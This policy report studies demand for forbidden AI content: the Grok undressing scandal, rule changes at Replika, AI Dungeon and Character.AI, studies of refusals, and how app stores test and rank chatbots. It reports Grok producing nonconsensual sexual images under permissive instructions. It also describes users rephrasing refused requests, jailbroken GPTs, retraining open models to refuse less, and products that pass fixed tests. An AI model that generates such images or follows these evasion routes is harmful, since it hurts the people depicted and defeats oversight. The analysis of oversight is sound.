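Grok became more popular during the scandal. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher on January 1–19 than on the same days in December, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok also rose into the top ten free iPhone apps, after ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT.

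Some of the new users surely came to undress people, but others may have come because Grok was in the news or because Musk was promoting a new model. People could also make the images on X without downloading the Grok app, so download counts could miss much of the demand for undressing. If daily figures showed that downloads dropped as soon as Grok limited image generation to paying users, while news coverage continued, free image-making was probably the main attraction.

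Better evidence on what people use Grok for came in June. Gruber (2026) quotes a report by The Information in which two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic was pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other sexual activity. The report attributes much of the consumer demand for Grok's video tools to its looser content rules.

That estimate suggests strong demand for sexual content among Grok's users, but not necessarily for content that xAI forbids. xAI permits much of this activity, including some nudity involving imaginary adults. A few heavy users can also generate much of the traffic, so traffic doesn't show how many people want this content.

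Sexual content can account for most of one chatbot's traffic even if most people don't want it from AI. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 chatbot users mainly want sexual content, and only one chatbot offers it. If that chatbot attracts all 200, along with 1% of the other 9,800, two-thirds of its users (200 of 298) will mainly want sexual content, compared with 2% of all chatbot users. A small provider could therefore do well by serving a minority that its larger rivals turn away, while a provider that already has most of the market would gain much less.

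### What the company says, and what the images have cost it

In a statement that Rankin reports, the company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blamed "bad actors" for abusing the image tool and said that it had responded quickly with stronger safeguards. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent had any place on X or in Grok. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked underage images generated by Grok, and that the company fixed the problem immediately when "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected.

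State governments blame Grok's design. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and that limiting the image tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". It also cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. New Mexico sued on December 1. It alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026).

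No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits also rely heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm what the Post found. But Grok's published instructions are hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders caused the whole problem.

Following demand has been expensive. According to InternetUA, SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some of them about Grok. The company hasn't published how much revenue the looser limits brought in, so it's unclear whether they paid off.

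### Where OpenAI held back

OpenAI considered a more limited move in the same direction. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. OpenAI's written rules became more permissive when it dropped its ban on romantic companionship, but letting builders offer something doesn't commit OpenAI to offering it in ChatGPT.

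OpenAI's decision on erotica is a fairly good example of a provider resisting demand, since Grok's traffic suggests that many people would have used the feature. But ChatGPT was already far more popular than Grok, so OpenAI had less to gain from the feature than xAI did.

OpenAI also restricts what its customers can train its models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini to win over simulated voters, OpenAI's system flagged the job as unsafe and rejected it. It accepted the same kind of training for sales pitches and social media posts.

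## What happens when rules are tightened

When a company tightens its rules, users who valued what they can no longer do are likely to complain, use the product less or look for it elsewhere. Users of AI story and companion apps have complained loudly after such changes, and some looked for less restricted rivals. But the best figures are counts of complaints, which don't reliably show how many users left.

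### Removals from the GPT Store

OpenAI responded very differently to two reports of rule-breaking GPTs. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804, and two weeks later 1,316 (73%) were gone. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI their findings, with examples of the conversations, and watched the store for two weeks after OpenAI replied. Only seven of the GPTs they had reported disappeared, which is 1.5% if they reported all 459 that failed their tests.

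One reason may be how OpenAI handled the second report. It replied after five days, expressed interest, and directed the team to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time. The team considered this unworkable for so many GPTs.

The evidence against the GPTs in Rodriguez's study was also harder to check. The GPTs in Shen's study advertised a forbidden purpose, so a reviewer could confirm most cases by reading the listing. Those in Rodriguez's study broke a rule in their answers, and a reviewer who repeated the request might get a different answer. The seven that disappeared included GPTs for simulating romantic partners, cheating on academic work and black-hat hacking, purposes that a reviewer could probably recognise from the listing.

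OpenAI also had less to gain from removing many of Rodriguez's GPTs. If it took down an essay-writing tutor, a student could get the same essay from plain ChatGPT, so changing the base model would do more.

Shen and colleagues found only five builders who made a new rule-breaking GPT after losing an earlier one. About 1,000 builders lost a GPT, assuming the 1,316 removed GPTs were spread among builders in the same way as all the misused GPTs. Most had probably invested little, since 92% of the builders in the study had made only one misused GPT.

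The true number may be higher, because the team would have missed anyone who returned under a new account or gave the replacement an innocent description, and its last crawl came only four weeks after the large removal. The builder who relisted "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" had already made it less conspicuous by dropping the last word. If OpenAI mainly removes GPTs that advertise their violations, the rule-breaking GPTs that remain will increasingly be ones that don't.

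Relisting is also weak evidence of demand, because publishing another GPT takes almost no effort. Neither team tracked where the users of removed GPTs went. A single purge lowers the share of rule-breaking GPTs only until new ones replace them, even if it far exceeds the break-even removal rate.

### Three apps compared

Users' reactions are easier to see when an app changes its rules for a large group at once.

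| | AI Dungeon | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2021 | February 2023 | November 2025 |
| New limit | A filter against sexual content involving minors | No erotic role-play | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Public reaction | Google Play rating fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6 | Negative Reddit posts rose from 23 to 141 a day | Praise from child-safety advocates and doubts about age checks |
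| Possible sign of departure | More than 6,000 people joined a rival's chat server | Reddit posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321 | Teenagers had to stop chatting, whether or not they wanted to |

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a game in which an AI model continues whatever story the player starts. The Utah startup Latitude built it on OpenAI's models. In 2021, OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children and told Latitude to act, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

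AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives Latitude's side. The company agreed with the ban, but had to choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence in general. It built its own and began testing it on April 26 without telling players.

The filter worked badly, reacting to the phrase "8-year-old laptop" and, one player told Vice, blocking a mother in a story from hugging her children goodbye. Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes anger about the mistakes and the loss of privacy. The reaction is therefore weak evidence about demand for the content that Latitude meant to ban.

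Players did want sexual content more generally. One player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories, examined 188,000, and found sexually explicit words in 31%. But Latitude promised to keep allowing sexual stories about consenting adults, so much of what players were defending was still allowed.

The game's rating fell mostly because players were protesting. Utah Business reported that they were deliberately driving the score down, which they could do while continuing to play. In a simple average, a fall from 4.8 to 2.6 takes about 14 new one-star ratings for every 10 existing ratings.

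The best sign that users were leaving is the growth of NovelAI, a new rival built on an open model, GPT-Neo. The Utah Business reporter watched its server on Discord, a chat platform, grow from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days. According to OpenAI's website, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 daily players at the time, so the new members could have equalled almost 30% of that number. But joining a server is free, and some members may have been curious outsiders. NovelAI also hadn't released even an early version, so members could show interest in switching but couldn't yet switch.

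Latitude itself later switched from OpenAI to another main AI provider and redesigned the game so that it no longer depended on a single one. In August 2021, it also stopped having staff read unpublished stories. Latitude lists these changes among its responses to the episode, although price and quality may also have influenced its choice of provider.

AI Dungeon later added Mixtral and MythoMax, two models that anyone can download. A reviewer in *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling* found their stories at least as consistent as those of the game's "puritanical" ChatGPT option, "without all the moralizing". When a developer switches models like this, users can get a less restricted product without leaving the app. OpenAI would lose the business, but the app's traffic would not show users moving.

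### Replika's ban on erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide at about the same time. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the removal as a response to the order. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied this to Reuters and said she wanted to limit the app to "PG-13 romance". On either account, Replika didn't remove erotic role-play because demand for it had fallen, so the removal is a useful test of demand.

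De Freitas and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of 12,793 posts made in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. The number of negative posts rose sixfold, but people also posted much more overall, so the negative share rose less, from about 25% to 38%. The team found no similar increase in the same period of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the ban very likely caused the anger.

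Happy posts also became more frequent, but the researchers read them and found mostly jokes, irony, nostalgia, and ways around the filter, so the increase is weak evidence that some users welcomed the ban.

The number of departures is much less clear. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that Replika claimed 250,000 paying subscribers at the time. Even if a different subscriber wrote each of the 321 posts mentioning refunds, those subscribers would be only 0.13% of that total. Many others may have wanted refunds without posting about it, but some who asked for one may have stayed.

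Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who considered himself married to his Replika, told Tong he was devastated when it began rejecting him. Weeks later he was still talking to it and occasionally noticing glimpses of its former personality. He also met a woman online who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began role-playing. Because he kept using Replika and found a substitute in a person rather than a rival product, user counts for Replika and its rivals would not have reflected his unhappiness or the substitute he found.

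Motherboard reported that in late March, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 return to the old version. The company evidently thought their complaints mattered, but the reversal doesn't show how much money it stood to lose. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had embraced sexual role-play once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex.

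The cut-off date created a natural experiment. People who joined in the last week of January could get erotic role-play back and those who joined in the first week of February could not, but the two groups were probably similar in most other ways. Replika could compare how many in each group were still subscribing six months later, which would be far better evidence of demand than Reddit posts.

*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people who complained about changes to their companions often asked for or recommended other platforms, mainly because those platforms allowed more erotic content and had looser moderation. These posts don't show that anyone switched. About a fifth of the posts studied concerned risky or unwanted behaviour, including unsolicited sexual advances, so a stricter filter might also keep some users who would otherwise leave.

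### Character.AI's ban for teenagers

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of chat a day, with further reductions to follow, according to Fortune (2025). The company also promised other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with its characters. Families had been suing the company, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how well the company would verify ages.

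This change is a poor test of demand for forbidden content because it removed a group of users from chat altogether. Known teenagers lost access whether they wanted sexual role-play or just a conversation with a friendly wizard, so their number of chats had to fall.

The company's own figures could also make the ban look more effective than it was. Suppose that 100 teenagers used the app, and that after the ban 40 pass as adults, 30 move to a rival and 30 give up AI companions. Character.AI would record no more open-ended chats by teenagers, although 70 of the 100 were still having them. Measuring migration would require following the same people across apps, or at least checking whether rivals gained young users in the weeks after November 25. Teenagers could have moved to Talkie, for example, which accepted users' word about their age.

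An earlier change at Character.AI suggests that a popular app can survive a stricter rule. Tong reported in March 2023 that the app had recently removed pornographic content, although the company said it had never supported any. Shortly afterwards the company raised more than $200 million, and the app's audience later grew far larger than Replika's. The app might have grown faster with pornography, but it attracted millions of people without openly offering it.

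### What people do after a refusal

Users experience a new rule mostly as refusals, so what they do after a refusal measures their reaction more directly than what they post on Reddit. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect whether people continue a conversation. The study used logs from two research projects that gave the public free access to chatbots.

A simple comparison would be misleading because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner even when they get an answer. Kireyev used the randomness of language models to get around this. The same model may refuse a request once and answer an almost identical one the next time. The study adjusted for the content of each request and a score for how risky it was, then estimated

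τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here *T* = 1 means the model refused. *Y*(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *Y*(0) is defined the same way for an answer. E means the average, so τ is how much refusals changed the chance of another message in the conversations where the model refused.

Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates. Seven showed a clear loss, between about 3 and 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. These are some of them:

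| Model | Conversations | Change in chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Extra risky requests | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Extra risky requests | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Extra risky requests | −9.8 points |
| GPT-4o | General traffic | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | Extra risky requests | −2.9 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Extra risky requests | +8.2 points (no clear effect) |

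Kireyev's adjustment for what people had asked made a large difference for some models. People were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal by Koala-13b, an early open model, but the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Something the study didn't measure, such as the style of a request, could still bias the results. In six of the 13 cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched requests to overturn the finding.

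People who stay after a refusal may not have accepted it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated the refused request or pushed it further. These users would count as highly engaged, although they were trying to get around the rules. This finding also fills a gap in Pasch's study of blind comparisons, which couldn't show whether people rephrase a refused request.

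Kireyev measured the end of a conversation, which doesn't show whether the user stopped using the chatbot. A user might end one conversation after a refusal and try the same thing in a new one a minute later. Users of these research sites were often enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to people who pay for a companion app.

### Strict providers and open rivals

Stricter rules at one company can also help another attract users. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They estimated a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. It covers users' choice between safe and risky requests and which language model they prefer, given that it might refuse.

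Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, even though they refused more often than open ones. Most users therefore seem to value quality more than permissiveness. But the refusals left some risky requests to open models that couldn't compete on quality alone. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

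A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Let *q* be the value of an answer to the user and *r* the chance of a refusal. A refusal is worth nothing to the user, so the expected value of asking is (1 − *r*)*q*. Suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 and an open model's are worth 7.

| Request | Refusal rates (proprietary, open) | Proprietary model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
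| Safe | 5%, 5% | 9.5 | 6.65 |
| Risky, separate policies | 60%, 10% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Risky, both strict | 60%, 60% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Risky, both lenient | 10%, 10% | 9.0 | 6.3 |

In this example, the open model wins only when the two policies differ. Making both strict or both lenient removes its advantage and helps the proprietary model. But making both lenient is much less safe, because the better model then answers most of the risky requests.

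Votes like these apply to a real market only if voting for an answer resembles choosing a product, which is as doubtful here as in Pasch's study of the same site. Users would also have to know roughly how often each model refuses before choosing one, and price and speed would have to matter little or favour both kinds of model equally.

A uniform rule would also have to work on models that people can download. Once someone has a copy, they can retrain it to refuse less and share the result as an "uncensored" version. Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use these versions, because one copy may sit unused while another serves every player of a game.

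The alternatives have become much better since 2021, when a player who left AI Dungeon for NovelAI had to accept a far smaller model than GPT-3. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that by December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A user who switches to get one forbidden feature now gives up much less quality on everything else. However, Raschka's comparison uses general benchmarks, and downloadable models aren't necessarily permissive. The largest also need expensive hardware, so most people would have to use them through an app or hosting company with its own rules.

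The users who most dislike a new rule may still find it hardest to switch apps. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. A rival app could offer Butterworth a less restricted model, but he would have to leave Lily Rose and start again with a new companion.

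## Oversight by marketplaces and providers

Besides removing products, a marketplace that wants less rule-breaking can test the ones people use most, keep unchecked products off its promoted lists, and stop rewarding popularity that comes from breaking a rule. OpenAI has the resources to test every custom GPT in its store, while outsiders can barely test a sample. Apple, Google and the EU all tightened their rules in 2026, but the changes mainly cover which products companies may offer, not how stores rank them.

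### Testing the products people use

A provider that tests only its base model will miss whatever builders add to it, such as the explicit personas of some romance GPTs. Testers therefore need to test each product as users get it, with its instructions, files and tools in place. Shen and colleagues recommend that marketplaces regularly test suspicious GPTs this way and compare their answers with the original model's. If a GPT gives more forbidden answers than the model does, its builder may have designed it for misuse. If both give the same forbidden answers, the provider should change the model.

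Testers who can't cover a whole store should choose products in proportion to their use. Suppose a store has 1,000 products and one of them accounts for 6% of sessions. A tester who picks 50 products at random has a 5% chance of including that one, but a tester who picks 50 sessions at random and tests the products they belong to has a chance of about 95% (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

Use in the GPT Store is spread over far more products, so 50 sessions would be too few there. The GPT that rewrites text to get past AI detectors had about 300,000 chats, roughly 0.07% of the 424 million chats with categorized GPTs.

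| Product | Chance of inclusion in 50 random listings | Chance of inclusion in 50 random sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product with 6% of use | 5% | 95% | 49 |
| Detector-evasion GPT with 0.07% of use | Less than 0.01% | 3.5% | About 4,200 |

A tester who picked listings at random would have to check 95% of the store, or about 718,000 GPTs, for the same chance of finding the detector-evasion GPT.

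Sampling by session also estimates rule-breaking products' share of use, which is what demand would raise. Builders who use scripts to inflate their chat counts would make their products more likely to be sampled. Nobody has to read users' conversations, because the store only needs to know which product each session used, and the tester then sends that product new requests.

The main drawback of sampling products by use is that it rarely selects small ones, and a chatbot with 50 users can still give one of them dangerous instructions. A store could spend most of its testing budget on this sample and the rest on random listings and products that users have reported.

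### What testing costs and who can do it

Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 testing 782 custom GPTs, with $3.99 going to writing the requests and $6.07 to judging the answers. At that rate, testing the 755,297 GPTs that Shen and colleagues found would cost about $9,700. Having a person spend five minutes on each GPT would cost about $1.25 per GPT in wages, or $944,000 for the whole collection. Neither figure includes the computing the GPTs would need to produce 3.8 million answers, at five per GPT.

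Time is the main obstacle for an outsider who wants to test every GPT. When Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests, a paying user could send 50 messages every three hours, so one account would need about 26 years to send five requests to each of the 755,297 GPTs. Shen and colleagues, who were limited to 40 prompts every three hours, estimated that sending each GPT one prompt would take four to six years. That estimate is consistent with one account running day and night. Their four accounts could have finished in under two years, but by then many of the GPTs would have changed.

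With a hundred accounts, researchers could send all five requests to every GPT in about three months. Getting permission is harder. OpenAI offers no API for custom GPTs, so Rodriguez's team automated the ChatGPT website, which broke OpenAI's terms of service. The researchers argue that the public benefit justified the violation. They left the automation code out of their public release because others could use it for spam or to copy the store's data, and they offer it only to researchers whose identity and aims they have checked.

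OpenAI therefore has a large say in who can audit its store. It could let approved researchers send test requests automatically, give them a sample of products chosen by how much they are used, and share records of past rankings, daily use and removals. With those records, researchers could see whether products grew faster after they started breaking rules, and whether OpenAI mostly removed popular or obscure ones. This would take some staff time and computing. Builders might object that rivals could learn from the data, but OpenAI could limit access much as Rodriguez's team limits access to its code.

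The totals that stores now publish are much less useful. In *Strengthening App Review Guidelines against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps*, a notice on its developer site, Apple reports that last year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Nobody outside Apple can calculate a removal rate from these figures, because outsiders don't know how many rule-breaking apps stayed in the store or how many people used them.

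### Why a fixed test is not enough

A store that always uses the same test gives an advantage to every product that passes it, including products that misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover. For example, a store might have 1,000 equally popular products, 200 of which break a rule. If the test catches 150 of these and the store removes them, the other 50 will have 5.9% of all use. If their use then grows 20% a month because people want what they offer, while use of compliant products grows 10%, their share will reach 15.1% after a year. Every product in the store will still pass the test, so the store's figures will show perfect compliance throughout.

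Products that pass a test but misbehave outside it can become common even if no builder cheats. Products differ by chance in where they misbehave, and the test removes only those that misbehave in the situations it covers. Users then favor the remaining products that misbehave elsewhere, and other builders copy them.

A narrow test can mislead, for example by covering only short conversations. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions in conversations with a simulated user who pushed them towards a particular harm. On average, 9.8% of the conversations were unsafe when the companion replied once and 28.1% when it replied seven times. Only about a sixth of the unsafe seven-reply conversations had become unsafe in the first reply.

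A short test can also rank products in the wrong order. In the same study, MiniMax-M3 looked at least as safe as GLM 5.3 Flash after one reply, with unsafe rates of 2.6% and 3.7% respectively. After seven replies, MiniMax-M3's rate was 18.5%, almost twice GLM's 9.6%. A store that promoted companions based on one reply might have favoured the less safe of the two. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because the simulated user was designed to cause trouble, but the comparison still holds for that kind of pressure.

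Fresh requests help even if they catch only some of the remaining rule-breakers. In the example with 50 survivors, removing just over 8.3% of them each month would be enough to reduce their share, as long as the removed products have average use. Testing the whole GPT Store every month would cost about $117,000 a year at Rodriguez and colleagues' rate, again excluding the cost of computing the answers. Longer conversations would cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for companions and other products that people use at length.

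Stores also need to retest products when builders edit them or when the provider changes the base model, since either can alter how a chatbot behaves. Shen and colleagues saw GPTs change on a large scale after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o and new tools in May 2024.

Builders may reasonably object that they can't prepare for a secret test. A store can address most of this objection by publishing the rule with examples, keeping only the exact test requests private, and showing builders the answers that failed.

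### Checking products before promoting them

A store can let anyone publish products but promote only those that pass a check. Products that fail would stay available, but popularity would no longer get them promoted. These checks would be very cheap for the GPT Store, whose homepage showed only about 200 GPTs at a time. Having a person review each one for five minutes would cost about $250 in total, or $13,000 a year if the whole homepage changed every week.

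The burden on builders could be larger. If a place on a list brings 50 extra chats a day, a product that waits a week for its check loses 350 chats, and a rival already on the list gains a lead that may last. Fast automated checks would shorten the delay, and the store could apply the same wait to everyone. A check before promotion also would not cover products that people find through search or links, as they found Virtual Sweetheart.

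The companion app Chai has described a stricter version, in which every new character had to pass a safety test before anyone could chat with it. According to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), the company fed thousands of past conversations to each new character, sampled its replies and ran a safety classifier on them. If the classifier found too many problems, Chai discarded the character. Past conversations make good test material because they reflect what people really say to companions, although users may not want the company to reuse their chats.

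The evidence that Chai's methods worked is weak. Chai's researchers measured the share of words in users' conversations that were sexual, violent, hateful or related to self-harm, and found that it fell after three rounds of updates in 2022 and 2023. But the updates also changed the base model, so the fall can't be attributed to the screening alone. The measure would also flag a love scene between consenting adults but miss a polite message that encouraged someone to stop eating.

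Shen and colleagues suggest that stores keep a record of each builder's violations and penalise repeat offenders. Judging by their data, this would have a modest effect. Of the 2,051 misused GPTs, 1,509 came from builders who made only one. The other 125 builders made 542, so at most 417 (20%) came after a builder's first misused GPT. The penalties would have missed some of these too, since one builder published 97 GPTs in four hours, before any record could have built up.

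### Changing what a ranking rewards

A store can rank products by use and still cancel the advantage of breaking a rule by lowering the ranking scores of products that break it. If a forbidden feature multiplies a product's use by *g*, the store has to multiply its score by less than 1/*g*. For a feature that brings 50% more chats, *g* is 1.5, so the score would have to fall by more than a third. A homework tutor that gained chats by writing essays would then rank lower than an equally good one that refused.

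Estimating *g* is hard because popular products differ in many other ways. A provider could do it by switching off the forbidden feature for a random group of users. A store that doesn't know *g* could leave confirmed rule-breakers out of its rankings. This is easier to explain to builders, but a single wrong judgment does much more harm.

Marketplaces could also rank companion apps by how many people still use them after several months, instead of by minutes of use or number of chats. This would help against behaviour that users dislike, such as pleading with them not to leave, but not against violations that users want, because someone who gets the forbidden role-play they came for may stay for years.

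Stores can also cut off an app's income. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Google safety director Ron Aquino (2026) writes that once Google has removed or suspended an app for content such as fake nudes, it blocks the app from advertising and earning money across its platforms. Such apps then can't use their income from fake nudes to outbid ordinary photo editors for Google's advertising. Google also acts against apps that advertise undressing people even if they can't do it. But the main penalty comes after Google has caught the app, so the app can still profit until then and perhaps use the money to advertise elsewhere.

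### Avoiding wrongful removals

Automated tests make few mistakes on single answers but can wrongly flag many products. Suppose an automated judge wrongly fails 2.5% of acceptable answers, about the overall error rate of the judge Rodriguez and colleagues used. If each product is tested on five answers and flagged when any of them fails, about 12% of products that follow the rules perfectly would be flagged. In a store with 99,000 compliant products and 1,000 that break the rules, that means about 11,800 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct ones.

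Requiring two bad answers would cut the false alarms to about 590, if the judge's errors are independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a judge that misreads one answer from a cybersecurity tutor will probably misread the next. The store would also miss products that broke the rule only once in five tries.

Shen and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they scored GPTs' descriptions. In a sample they labelled by hand, 74% of the GPTs above their chosen cut-off were misused, and the cut-off caught 83% of the misused ones. A much stricter cut-off raised the share of flagged GPTs that were misused only to 81%, and it caught just 21% of the misused ones. Many mistakes come from small differences in wording. For example, a GPT that detects fake news has a description very similar to that of one that writes it.

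A person should check each flagged product before the store removes it. If OpenAI had automatically removed all 3,166 GPTs that the software flagged, it would have taken down 1,115 that at least one of the two researchers considered acceptable. Having two people each spend five minutes on each flagged GPT would cost about $7,900. While a case is open, the store can stop promoting the product but leave it available. Builders also need a way to appeal, which takes time. Aquino warns that reviews and appeals may be slower for AI apps than for other apps.

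### Apple's and Google's rules

Apple now treats romantic chatbots much like dating apps. Since November 16, 2026, Apple has asked developers whether their apps include "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apps that do get a minimum age rating of 18+. Developers must answer when they update an app, and by January 12, 2027 at the latest. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) notes that the change could affect Character.AI and Replika, though Apple hasn't confirmed how it will rate them.

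Apple's age rating rule for chatbot companions depends more on a continuing relationship than on how explicit the content is. Its *Age ratings values and definitions* describes a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" that has sexual or romantic exchanges with the user. An app with an occasional sensual scene can be rated 13+, while one whose chatbot plays a boyfriend gets 18+ even without sexual content.

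Developers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the rule may initially hurt honest developers the most. If two companion apps flirt but only one developer admits it, the other app keeps a lower age rating and a larger potential audience. Apple would have to talk to the chatbots to prevent this. An adult rating alone also did little to keep children off Talkie.

Apple changed its guidelines in October as well. Apps must now prevent sexual images of real people made without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and developers who fail to do so risk removal. Another change clarifies the ban on apps that hide what they do during review and reveal it after approval. Apple can expel developers who do this from both the store and its developer program. Enforcing the ban requires repeated testing because these apps behave differently after approval.

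Google Play is stricter than Apple about some AI companion apps. Google lists AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" among its examples of violations, and its policy explicitly covers chatbots. An erotic companion that avoids graphic content might be acceptable on the App Store with an 18+ rating but banned from Google Play. A study that counted rule-breaking apps would get a different total for each store, even if it tested the same apps.

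Google's rules on romance are less specific. Its *Policy announcement* (2025) requires dating and matchmaking apps to block minors but does not mention AI companions. Google's list of policy changes for August 2026 to August 2027 has no rule specifically for AI companions either.

Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy also requires AI apps to let users report offensive content to the developer. These reports can reveal violations that users don't want, such as a companion that won't stop making advances. They are much less likely to reveal violations that users asked for, because those users have no reason to complain. The developer who receives the reports may also be profiting from the behaviour.

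Google's own testing could fill part of that gap. According to Aquino, Google Play repeatedly tests whether apps can make nonconsensual sexual images, and has reviewed thousands of apps. Developers must give reviewers access to every AI feature, including paid features and those available only in certain countries. Google also takes reports from outside specialists. It has not published how many apps fail these tests, so it is hard to tell whether repeated testing catches more than a single review would.

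### Bans and inquiries by governments

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers both selling and using such systems. The Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

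The EU ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. Providers also may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making nudified images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This requirement gives providers a reason to fix the underlying models, which a law against undressing apps alone would leave as they are. Fixing a model would change many apps at once.

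NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still available on the afternoon of the ban's first day, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the traffic figures suggest a limit to what it can do. Even if the sites lost every EU visitor, they might keep about five-sixths of their traffic.

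The European Commission has also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. If the companies' answers include search rankings and advertising records, they could reveal more than a count of removed apps.

US state laws on companion chatbots mainly regulate the conversation itself. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements, adds protections for minors such as reminders to take a break, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Both laws apply to the companies that run the chatbots and don't regulate how app stores rank the products.

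The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information that researchers can't get. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement, how they approve characters and how they test for harm. If any of these companies has compared how much people use its chatbot with and without a forbidden feature, its records would be better evidence about demand than anything public.

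### Whose interests the rules serve

Many rule-breaking products are legal, and adults may have good reasons to want them. Someone who is lonely, disabled or recently widowed may value a romantic companion that a provider would rather not host. Age ratings restrict adults less than bans do, although they can require them to prove their age. Apple bars graphic sexual content from its store but notes that developers may offer it through other marketplaces or websites. This leaves adults a choice but moves the products to places where Apple's reviewers don't check them.

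Enforcing a provider's rules does not necessarily protect the public. A provider might enforce its ban on political campaigning, a lawful activity, but have no rule against a companion that tells a depressed user they need nobody else. An auditor should therefore record harm and rule-breaking separately. Otherwise, a store could report fewer violations every year by removing harmless products or by dropping a rule, as OpenAI did with romance.

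Marketplaces also earn money from the products they are supposed to police. If an undressing app takes in $100,000 a month and the store keeps 30%, the store earns $30,000 for each month it delays removing the app. Making the store repay its commission would take away that gain. But if the store had to repay only for apps it removed itself, it could keep more money by looking less hard. Repayment would work better if it were triggered by a finding from a regulator or outside auditor, who would need enough access to the store to investigate.
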